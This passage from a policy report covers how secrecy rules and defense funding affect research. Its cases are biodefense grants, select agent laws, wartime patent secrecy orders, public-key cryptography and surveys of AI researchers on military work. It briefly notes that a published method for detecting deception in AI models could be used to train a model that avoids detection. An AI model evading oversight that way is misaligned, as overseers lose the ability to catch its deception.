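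Civilian funding did grow during these years. In the government's joint program for networking and information technology, the foundation's budget rose from $643 million in 2002 to a requested $803 million for 2006, while DARPA's fell from $263 million to $176 million. The foundation's gain was nearly twice DARPA's loss. The 2027 budget request would cut basic AI research at both the foundation and the Pentagon, so the foundation would not make up for the Pentagon's cut.

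### The biodefense boom and the microbiologists' letter

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several American addresses, infecting 22 people and killing five. The government responded by funding biodefense research to produce vaccines, drugs and tests for germs that an attacker might use. Most of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its biodefense budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1,658 million in 2005, about fortyfold, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

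That document was a reply to an open letter from 758 microbiologists, who said that biodefense was taking money from basic research, the science journalist Miller reported in *Scientists*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organized the letter. The signers had all received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology or helped to award them. They counted a fifteenfold increase since 2001 in grants for bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, and a decline in grants for other bacteria, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Another 77 scientists on the NIH's staff made similar complaints, Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

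NIAID found three faults in the letter's count. The signers had looked at grants from only four review panels, when as many as 30 handled work on bacterial physiology. They had searched grant summaries for the names of diseases, although a summary can mention plague when the project is about something else. They had also compared five years before the change with four years and four months after it, which alone would make a steady flow of grants appear to fall by 13 percent.

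NIAID's own figures are more complete.

| Research project grants | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense, number | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| All other, number | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| All other, $ millions | 1,324 | 1,483 | 1,622 |

The number of grants for research outside biodefense was almost the same in 2005 as in 2001, and the money for them rose by 22 percent because the average grant got larger. NIAID's whole budget outside biodefense grew by 32 percent over the same period, slightly more than the budget of the rest of the NIH. If biodefense had displaced much other work, NIAID's budget for that work should have grown more slowly than the rest of the NIH's. NIAID also argued that the $1.5 billion a year was new money, which the White House would otherwise have given to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, a claim that is plausible but impossible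 to check.

NIAID's denial that any money was diverted was slightly overstated. After Congress withdrew funds for buying anthrax vaccine, NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, had to find $233 million over two years. He planned to take half of the first year's share, about $58 million, from programs outside biodefense, which was 2 percent of those programs' budget.

NIAID had the better count of overall funding, but it did not refute the signers' narrower claim about basic research on ordinary bacteria. Its "other" grants included research on AIDS and malaria, and its chart of all grants in bacterial physiology did not separate biodefense projects from the rest. Biodefense money now also paid for some studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had previously supported, and for work on salmonella, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis, so a microbiologist could move into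 "biodefense" without changing organisms.

As further reassurance, NIAID noted that in 2004 it funded 25.9 percent of biodefense applications and 23.5 percent of the others. But the rates would also be similar if scientists had moved toward the new money until their chances evened out. At those rates, the 316 biodefense awards and 845 others came from about 1,200 biodefense applications and 3,600 others. About a quarter of all applications were therefore for biodefense, which had accounted for under 3 percent of grants in 2001. Some of the increase is relabeling, but it suggests that many scientists changed what they proposed to study, even though the older programs kept their budgets.

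### Research on regulated pathogens

The new rules applied to "select agents", the dangerous germs and toxins on an official list. Since 1997, laboratories had needed to register only if they shipped or received a listed agent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from possessing one, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required every laboratory that held a listed agent to register, and everyone with access to pass a government security check.

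In a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and co-authors tried to measure how these laws affected research. They counted papers on two listed agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and divided the counts by federal research funding. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list. The table gives their results as reported by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

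| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper, after as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The number of papers on the regulated organisms rose markedly each year, so the laws did not stop the work. *'Select agent' regulations may have boosted cost of research* (2010), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, presented the higher cost as the laws' main effect. Papers on *Klebsiella*, which the laws did not cover, also became more expensive, so some of the increase had other causes. Dividing by that rise leaves a 3.7-fold increase in cost per paper for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

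Even these smaller figures combine the effect of the rules with the effect of the money. *Klebsiella* was not subject to the rules, but it probably wasn't part of the biodefense funding boom either. A sudden increase in funding lowers the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, because papers appear years after the grant. Suppose a field publishes ten papers per million dollars, two years after receiving the money, and its budget jumps from $10 million to $50 million. For two years it will still publish 100 papers annually, which is now two per million dollars, though its scientists are as productive as before. Some of the new money also went into developing vaccines and drugs, which produces fewer papers than basic research.

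Anthrax and Ebola were subject to the same laws, yet the cost of a paper rose far more for anthrax, which is another reason for doubt. Anthrax was the germ in the letters, and a larger rush of money could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Ebola laboratories already worked under the strictest safety conditions and had less to add.

Morse concluded that the study could not attribute the increase to the rules, because it did not consider the type of research, the price of laboratory animals or the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. Morse was not neutral, since he worked for the agency that enforces the rules and had co-chaired the committee that designed their first version. His first two objections are still sound. The third is weaker, because that growth should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well.

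A better test would use organisms for which research funding rose but the select agent rules did not apply. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's funding rose by 270 percent for salmonella and 617 percent for campylobacter, partly from biodefense money, and neither bacterium is a select agent. If papers per dollar fell as steeply for these bacteria as for anthrax, the money would be the more likely cause, whereas a fall no greater than that for *Klebsiella* would make the rules the more likely cause.

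There is some direct evidence that the rules burdened researchers. In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. Scientists interviewed by Dias and co-authors complained of paperwork and slow transfers of organisms, especially to foreign partners, but most thought collaboration had increased.

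Publication records show that more organizations took part in anthrax and Ebola research after 2002, and that work did not become concentrated in a few approved centers. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. For anthrax, they declined only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The access rules affected that research least directly, so they are unlikely to explain the decline. Foreign partners may have lost interest, or well-funded American groups may have needed them less.

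The change in careers was clearer. Many new authors entered research on the regulated organisms and soon left, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Some were probably graduate students who finished a degree and moved on. The boom led more people to work on these organisms but was less successful at creating long-term specialists.

### Computer security as a parallel to AI safety

Computer security in 2005 resembled AI safety research in several ways. It was a small specialty within computer science, it had both civilian and military uses, and companies had limited reasons to fund its long-term research. A presidential advisory committee estimated in March 2005 that American universities had fewer than 250 active specialists. It found that federal money had shifted from long-term to short-term work and from civilian to military purposes, and that classified results were unavailable to the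 people protecting civilian networks. The committee's summary is in the House Committee on Science record.

DARPA's unclassified security budget fell by about half between 2001 and 2004, but the part that went to universities fell from $20 million to $4 million. DARPA must therefore also have moved some of the remaining unclassified work away from universities. The National Science Foundation could not support all the researchers who lost this funding. According to Wulf, it funded only about 8 percent of the proposals to its new security program.

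Tether expected civilian networks to benefit eventually, as they had from DARPA's work on the internet. But that work was open from the start. Its success is a reason to expect benefits when the military funds open research, but it is little evidence about classified research.

This suggests that a larger military budget could coincide with less open work on AI safety, even if officials considered the subject important. A few program managers could cause much of the change, because a field of 250 people depends on a small number of grants. The case cannot show whether the public ended up less safe, because the record does not include what the classified projects found or whether anyone used the findings to protect civilian systems.

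Biology is a more encouraging precedent, but for a different kind of restriction. The select agent laws controlled who could handle dangerous material and left scientists free to publish most results. A similar rule for AI might limit access to the most capable models but let researchers publish what they learn from testing them. Research output on the regulated germs grew under these laws, but only with a great deal of new money. Nobody has observed how such rules affect a field with a flat budget, which many independent AI safety researchers could face.

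Neither precedent establishes how quickly a small field can use new funds. Wulf warned the committee that the best researchers avoid subjects that look like fads, because academic reputations take decades to build. The rapid turnover among researchers publishing on anthrax and Ebola fits that warning. But AI safety researchers do not need high-containment laboratories, so new money could produce results sooner than it did in biodefense if they can get access to the models they want to study.

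## Measured and documented effects of secrecy

The select agent laws mainly limited access to germs, but other American laws restrict information itself. Their effects are easiest to study in patents, because the government eventually released thousands of inventions it had kept secret, and economists could then check what other inventors had done in the meantime. Cryptography, the science of codes, is also well documented, because British intelligence later disclosed what it had discovered.

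### How the law closes research

| Legal means | What it restricts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | All access by people without a clearance and a need to know | Generally covers only information that the government owns, pays for or controls |
| Patent secrecy order | Publishing an invention, or patenting it abroad | Lasts one year, but the government can renew it |
| Export controls | Giving technical data to foreign nationals without a license | Cover only listed technologies, with exemptions |
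| Prepublication review | Publishing before an agency has read the manuscript | Depends on a contract, a grant or the researcher's consent |
| Limits on foreign staff | Visas, or work on a project by people of certain nationalities | Does not restrict publication |

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes all five, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) reviewed most of them.

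Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the limit on classification. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making them is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private scientist with no government money. A court once used this law to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bombs that drew on public sources, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The court lifted its order after a newspaper published similar information. No comparable law covers AI, so the government cannot simply classify what a company discovers with its own money.

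An inventor who violates a patent secrecy order risks two years in prison. Such orders are now rare. The patent office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022).

Export controls affect universities more often, because explaining a listed technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Officials have also applied the controls to open scientific meetings there because foreigners might be in the audience.

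Immigration rules can have a similar effect even when secrecy is not their purpose. AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026) noted that the Department of Homeland Security decided in 2026 to admit holders of certain visas for fixed periods, instead of for as long as they keep their student or visitor status.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Around 1980, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, to consider tighter controls on research. The panel found that much military technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open publications. It worried more about the practical know-how that visitors gain by working on a project for a long time.

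The panel recommended leaving university research entirely unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Soviet access to it would bring a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

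The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded work that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. For a few cases in between, it accepted milder contract terms. An agency could bar citizens of certain countries from a project and take 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" (staying ahead through faster research) to security by secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) called the report a landmark that pushed back against demands for more secrecy in government-funded science.

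Some AI safety research would meet the first two conditions, since AI advances quickly and has military uses. Little of it would meet the fourth, because researchers in many countries, including China, study the same problems and publish their results.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive left the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to use classification (White House, 1985). They were to decide whether classification was appropriate before making the award, so a professor would know the conditions before starting the work.

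The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That excludes proprietary research, which leaves much of the work inside AI companies unprotected. The definition is also somewhat circular. A professor who signs a contract letting the sponsor block publication may no longer be doing fundamental research, even if the experiments are the same.

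The policy also left in place restrictions that Congress had written into law, such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

NSDD-189 is probably still in force in 2026. The Bush administration confirmed it in November 2001, and an undated Stanford University page, *National Security Decision Directive 189*, lists it among the university's research policies. No president appears to have publicly repealed it. A president can replace such a directive without a vote in Congress, so it protects open research less securely than a law would.

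### Inventions the patent office kept secret

In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. By the end of the Second World War the office had issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. The secret applications included inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office canceled nearly all of the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

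Gross compared secret patents by how long they had been secret, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy and comparing secret patents with others would be misleading. The secrecy orders had a common end date, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for only months. If secrecy reduces later use of an invention, the early secret patents should be used less than the late ones, relative to patents of the same age and type that officials had reviewed but left open.

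Among inventors without a government contract for war research, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any later citation than patents that were reviewed but left open. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to, a difference of about 13 points. The effect came mainly from citations in patents that other people filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded later. A few years of work based on the secret inventions therefore seem to be missing, but the inventions were not permanently forgotten.

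Government contractors showed no such loss, and the effect across all inventors combined was not statistically significant. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain the difference.

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross's estimates imply that when half of a firm's patent applications in a field were made secret, the firm's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–1950 fell by about 20 percentage points if it had no war research contract. In 1956–1960, long after most orders had ended, the chance was still about 13 points lower. Some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents. But small firms reacted more strongly than large ones, which Gross considers a sign that they did less research.

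Product catalogs from the chemical company Du Pont show a shorter delay. About 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and searched for them in the text of other patents and in books. The use of stems from secret patents showed no relative increase before 1945, when it jumped.

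These results describe individual inventions and firms, not the whole economy. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small. The patent office did not print citations until 1947, so citation data omit some of the earliest follow-up work.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Wartime research was unusual, so a study of later secrecy orders is a useful check. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examined patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and later released.

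Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents it built on. Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 each have three citations by 1986. That year, one leads to an invention that officials make secret, and the other leads to an invention that the patent office publishes normally. If inventors learn from published inventions, the second antenna patent should receive more citations from then on.

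De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched older patents by technology, filing year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and citations already received. In their main sample, 505 of these patents were ones that inventions kept secret for more than three years had built on, and 1,244 were ones that open inventions had built on. The first group received 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy period, which is 41 percent of the full sample's average and 36 percent of the open group's average. A statistical model designed for counts gave a loss of 29 percent. The gap did not close in the five years after the government released the inventions.

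The study also included a test of secrecy orders that should have had no effect. American patents were not public until the patent office granted them, usually after about two years, so an order that lasted less than a year did not delay publication. Citations did not fall significantly for those orders.

One objection is that research on a secret invention may have continued in classified programs, where it would not lead to public patents. To check this, de Rassenfosse and colleagues grouped the citations by who made them and by field.

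| Source of later citations | Average number | Change under secrecy | Change as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon research contractors | 2.20 | −0.60 | −27% |
| Everyone else | 1.26 | −0.90 | −72% |
| Fields with some secrecy orders | 2.67 | −1.12 | −42% |
| Fields with no secrecy orders | 0.63 | −0.24 | −38% |

The decline was larger among inventors outside the defense industry than among Pentagon contractors, even in absolute terms, which suggests that the research did not simply move into classified programs. The decline was also clear among inventors more than 500 kilometers from the older patent's owner, but not significant among those closer. Nearby inventors may have learned about the work through personal contacts or common local knowledge, while distant inventors depended more on publication.

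### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Patents are a better measure of technology than of science. For science, the closest evidence comes from the First World War, when scientists in Germany and its allied countries lost contact with those in Britain, France and later the United States. Journals arrived late, organizers canceled conferences, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies after the war. Many scientists could no longer read each other's recent work, although the cause was not a secrecy law.

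*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses papers from 160 leading journals, 2.5 million US patents, Nobel Prize nominations and lists of university scientists. After war broke out in 1914, the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of home research. Citations of prewar enemy research did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism.

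Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for instance, had depended more on foreign work than American biologists had. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

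After losing access to research, scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most productive scientists also lost the most. Closing a few important papers could therefore do more harm than their number suggests.

The war also disrupted science in other ways, but the comparison accounts for much of this. The results held when Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field on the same side, and when they excluded chemists, who did the most weapons work. But the war cut scientists off much more completely than a typical secrecy rule does, so the 30 percent figure should not be applied directly to a partly closed field like AI safety.

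### Public-key cryptography, in secret and in the open

With traditional codes, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea of public-key encryption in a secret paper in 1970. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and their colleague Malcolm Williamson developed another. GCHQ kept the work secret and reportedly hesitated to use it because it was unsure the method was secure, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

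Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same basic idea in 1976 without seeing any classified work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon found a practical method, now called RSA, which was essentially the one Cocks had discovered.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the Stanford technique as classified. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the agency had several reasons to oppose publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. Published research might also reveal how to attack American codes, and some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War.

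In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society about to hold a cryptography symposium that presenting the papers might violate export controls. His letter gave only a home address. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters if necessary. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone.

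The government also used patent secrecy. In 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused public protests, and the office canceled them within months.

A third approach was to control funding. The National Science Foundation had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review its grant proposals in cryptography, but kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to 60 days any results that might need classification. MIT objected to this wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981 after MIT and the foundation agreed on a different version.

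A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's general counsel recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review when they submitted them to a journal. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, the only dissenter, warned that the voluntary system might become compulsory. Others feared that it would spread to other fields. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported the argument that security review should stay separate from funding decisions.

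By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with their authors. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the agency had requested few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. That judgment may not account for students who quietly chose another subject, and it covers only papers, not products. In 1996 the government still treated most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions for export purposes. Banisar's *Stopping Science* describes such controls as part of the government's long effort to preserve its ability to monitor communications.

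GCHQ finally released its account in December 1997 (Schneier, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, 1998). Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery independently, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education.

British secrecy kept the idea from the public for about six years, and the practical method for about four. The public then gained a great deal from open research. The methods that Diffie and Hellman introduced are the foundation of most commonly used internet security protocols, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that banks and businesses needed strong codes, just as soldiers and diplomats did. The NSA's loss is harder to judge. Some foreign messages surely became more difficult to read, but the public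 record does not show how many or how important they were.

This kind of review would be much harder in AI. Wallerstein noted that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency with the expertise to judge those papers. AI researchers publish many thousands of papers a year, and no single agency has comparable expertise in all of their topics.

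### The case for and against closed safety research

Preventing misuse is the most direct reason to keep some AI safety research secret. A researcher testing a model might find a way to make it help with a biological weapon, and attackers could learn the method from a detailed paper. Scientists have sometimes voluntarily limited what they publish. Atomic physicists stopped publishing some of their basic research before the US government recognized its military importance.

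Secrecy kept the technical details in wartime patents from the public for several years. In cryptography, however, other researchers independently made a discovery that had been kept secret. Secrecy is therefore most useful when it gives developers time to fix a problem. Delaying a paper about a model's weakness does little harm if the company can correct the weakness in three months and publish then. But when nobody knows how to correct it, secrecy also excludes people who might find a solution.

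Secrecy could also keep a country from helping its rivals. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could improve a rival army's systems too. But Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to foreign research slowed scientists on both sides, including American biochemists who stopped receiving German research. The National Academies made a similar point about the Cold War, when American openness gave the United States access to Soviet science. A country may also want its rivals to have safety methods if an accident with their AI could affect people elsewhere.

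Secrecy makes people repeat work. Researchers at Stanford and MIT had to rediscover public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had already developed in secret. The direct cost was small because only a few mathematicians were involved, and the work was not entirely wasted because Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures. Repeating AI safety experiments could be much more expensive if each company had to train large models to discover the same failure.

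Errors may also survive longer in closed research. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published another public-key method in 1978, and Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. Anyone who had adopted it in secret might have relied on it for much longer. GCHQ reportedly had doubts about its own discovery, which it could have settled more easily if outside mathematicians had been able to try to break the method. Similarly, an AI company that tests its own monitoring system may overlook a weakness that an outsider would find.

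Still, secret knowledge can sometimes protect the public. In the 1970s the NSA suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard, a code for civilian use. Some of them appear to have strengthened it against an attack that few people outside the agency knew about. But the final version had a 56-bit key instead of the 128-bit key in IBM's original design, which made the code considerably weaker. Outsiders could not tell which changes helped, and many suspected that the agency had built in a hidden weakness. A military laboratory that improved a civilian AI model without explaining how might face the same suspicion.

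Slow diffusion is the best-measured downside of secrecy, but whether it is a downside depends on the research. Officials may want less follow-up work on a new explosive, for example. The studies measure the inventions lost to secrecy but not the attacks or enemy weapons it may have prevented, so they cannot show whether secrecy was worthwhile overall. Publication is more likely to be worthwhile for a method that detects deception in AI models, because the method's value depends on many developers using it. However, someone could also use the published description to train a model that avoids detection.

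Sharing results within a trusted group is a possible compromise. Gross found no loss of follow-up work when secret inventions came from government contractors, who could get permission to share them with other military suppliers. AI companies with security clearances might likewise keep learning from one another. Universities and small nonprofits would probably lose the most, as inventors outside the defense industry did, unless some of their researchers could join the group.

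## Surveys and job moves of AI researchers

The effect of a defense build-up on AI research depends partly on whether AI researchers will do military work. Surveys covered this question between 2019 and 2021. Since then, the better evidence has come from what employees did when their companies signed military contracts.

### What AI professionals told surveys

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the most detailed survey. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them in spring 2020, and 160 (4 percent) replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 39 percent were neutral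 and the rest were negative.

Respondents' willingness to take part depended heavily on the type of project. Each read about one of five invented Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42 percent were. These groups were tiny, so the percentages are imprecise. The 42 percent represents eight people and is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was still statistically significant when Aiken and colleagues combined the American and international versions of each.

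Respondents who disliked military work mostly worried about how the Pentagon would use the results. Only 6 percent of them chose security clearances as a complaint, and the same share chose projects with too few resources. Respondents who liked military work mentioned both more often. Faster clearances would therefore help the Pentagon recruit people who already want to work for it, but would win over few others. A majority of all respondents said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, but the 2027 request would cut funding for basic research.

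With a 4 percent response rate, a modest difference in who replied could change the main result. If people with negative views were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true shares would be about 37 percent negative and 31 percent positive. Aiken and colleagues checked for such a bias by not mentioning national security in some invitations. The response rate hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but they still called their results preliminary.

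They also compared their findings on trust with a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. That survey, which had 524 respondents and a response rate of 17 percent, also found that views depended on the type of project. About 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

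The RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the military, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked at large Silicon Valley companies or defense contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments, so most were not AI researchers. CSET later compared the two surveys and reported that RAND's respondents were comfortable with most military uses of AI, but that 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent. RAND asked how people felt about various uses, not whether they would work on them, and someone may accept a military use, such as targeting software for the Army, without being willing to work on it.

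RAND found that almost 20 percent of the engineers at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with under 2 percent in Silicon Valley, according to ExecutiveGov. In the CSET survey, people who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them. Experience may improve people's opinion of the military, or people who already think well of it may choose those jobs.

All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and the use of general-purpose language models on classified networks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, published in March 2026 with data from the summer of 2024. Invitations went to 99,516 people around the world who had published AI papers. The response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis uses 4,260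 responses, or 4.3 percent of the people invited. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in health care or education. Because 77 percent of them worked in universities or research organizations, this is useful evidence about the people who do much of the open research. But the question was about what governments should fund, and a professor who would prefer more money for medical AI may still apply for a military grant if that is what is available.

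The 2026 surveys covered groups other than AI workers. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned national security professionals for Tkeshelashvili (2026), *AI and the Future of National Security*. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a February poll of 1,976 American adults. In that poll, 47 percent considered it government overreach to penalize Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, while 29 percent considered the penalty necessary. No one seems to have asked AI workers CSET's questions again since the dispute over Anthropic's limits.

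### From Project Maven to the letters of 2026

In 2018 Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it and several resigned. Google let the contract end and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The episode set back the Pentagon's plans for military AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Microsoft employees objected the same year to their company's bid for a large military cloud contract, but Microsoft did not withdraw the bid and won the contract.

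Google dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which they signed to urge their own companies to refuse the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*). In April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to reject all classified military work (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026).

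The table compares the number of signatures with each company's number of employees. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. OpenAI had several thousand employees in early 2026, so its percentage is approximate.

| Letter | Signatures | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | more than 3,000 | about 4% |
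| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google, February 28, 2026 | 573 | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI, February 28, 2026 | 93 | 2 to 3% |
| Google, classified work, early May 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |

The February counts come from *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, an article on a minor website, WrittenlyHub, but they are consistent with the total of nearly 900 that Fortune (2026) reported ten days later.

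The share of Google employees who signed was roughly an eighth of what it had been in 2018, but opposition may not have fallen as much. Alphabet's total headcount includes sales staff and data center technicians, and the share could be many times higher at Google DeepMind, the AI division, which has only several thousand employees. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a researcher who said some people at DeepMind had not heard of the April letter or the contract. The signers chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what other employees think. Some who did not sign may have supported the contract, while others may have feared for their jobs or visas.

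Google signed the contract anyway, agreeing that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, and told employees that it was proud to work with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the reporter that employees had lost influence because layoffs had made them more cautious and managers expected AI to replace some engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organize.

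Competition among AI companies further weakened employees' influence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the companies, said the department wanted all of them as suppliers on the same terms, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). If Google had refused, the Pentagon could still have used models from OpenAI or xAI. Employees can therefore make their own company lose a contract without depriving the military of the technology, an argument managers can make more strongly now than in 2018.

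Protest has still had some effect. After employees objected and customers boycotted the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), an essay that urges AI researchers to refuse military work, reports that a campaign by Microsoft employees helped persuade the company to reduce its work for the Israeli military. In both cases employees won changes to the terms or scope of the work, but the company kept its military customer.

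### Resignations

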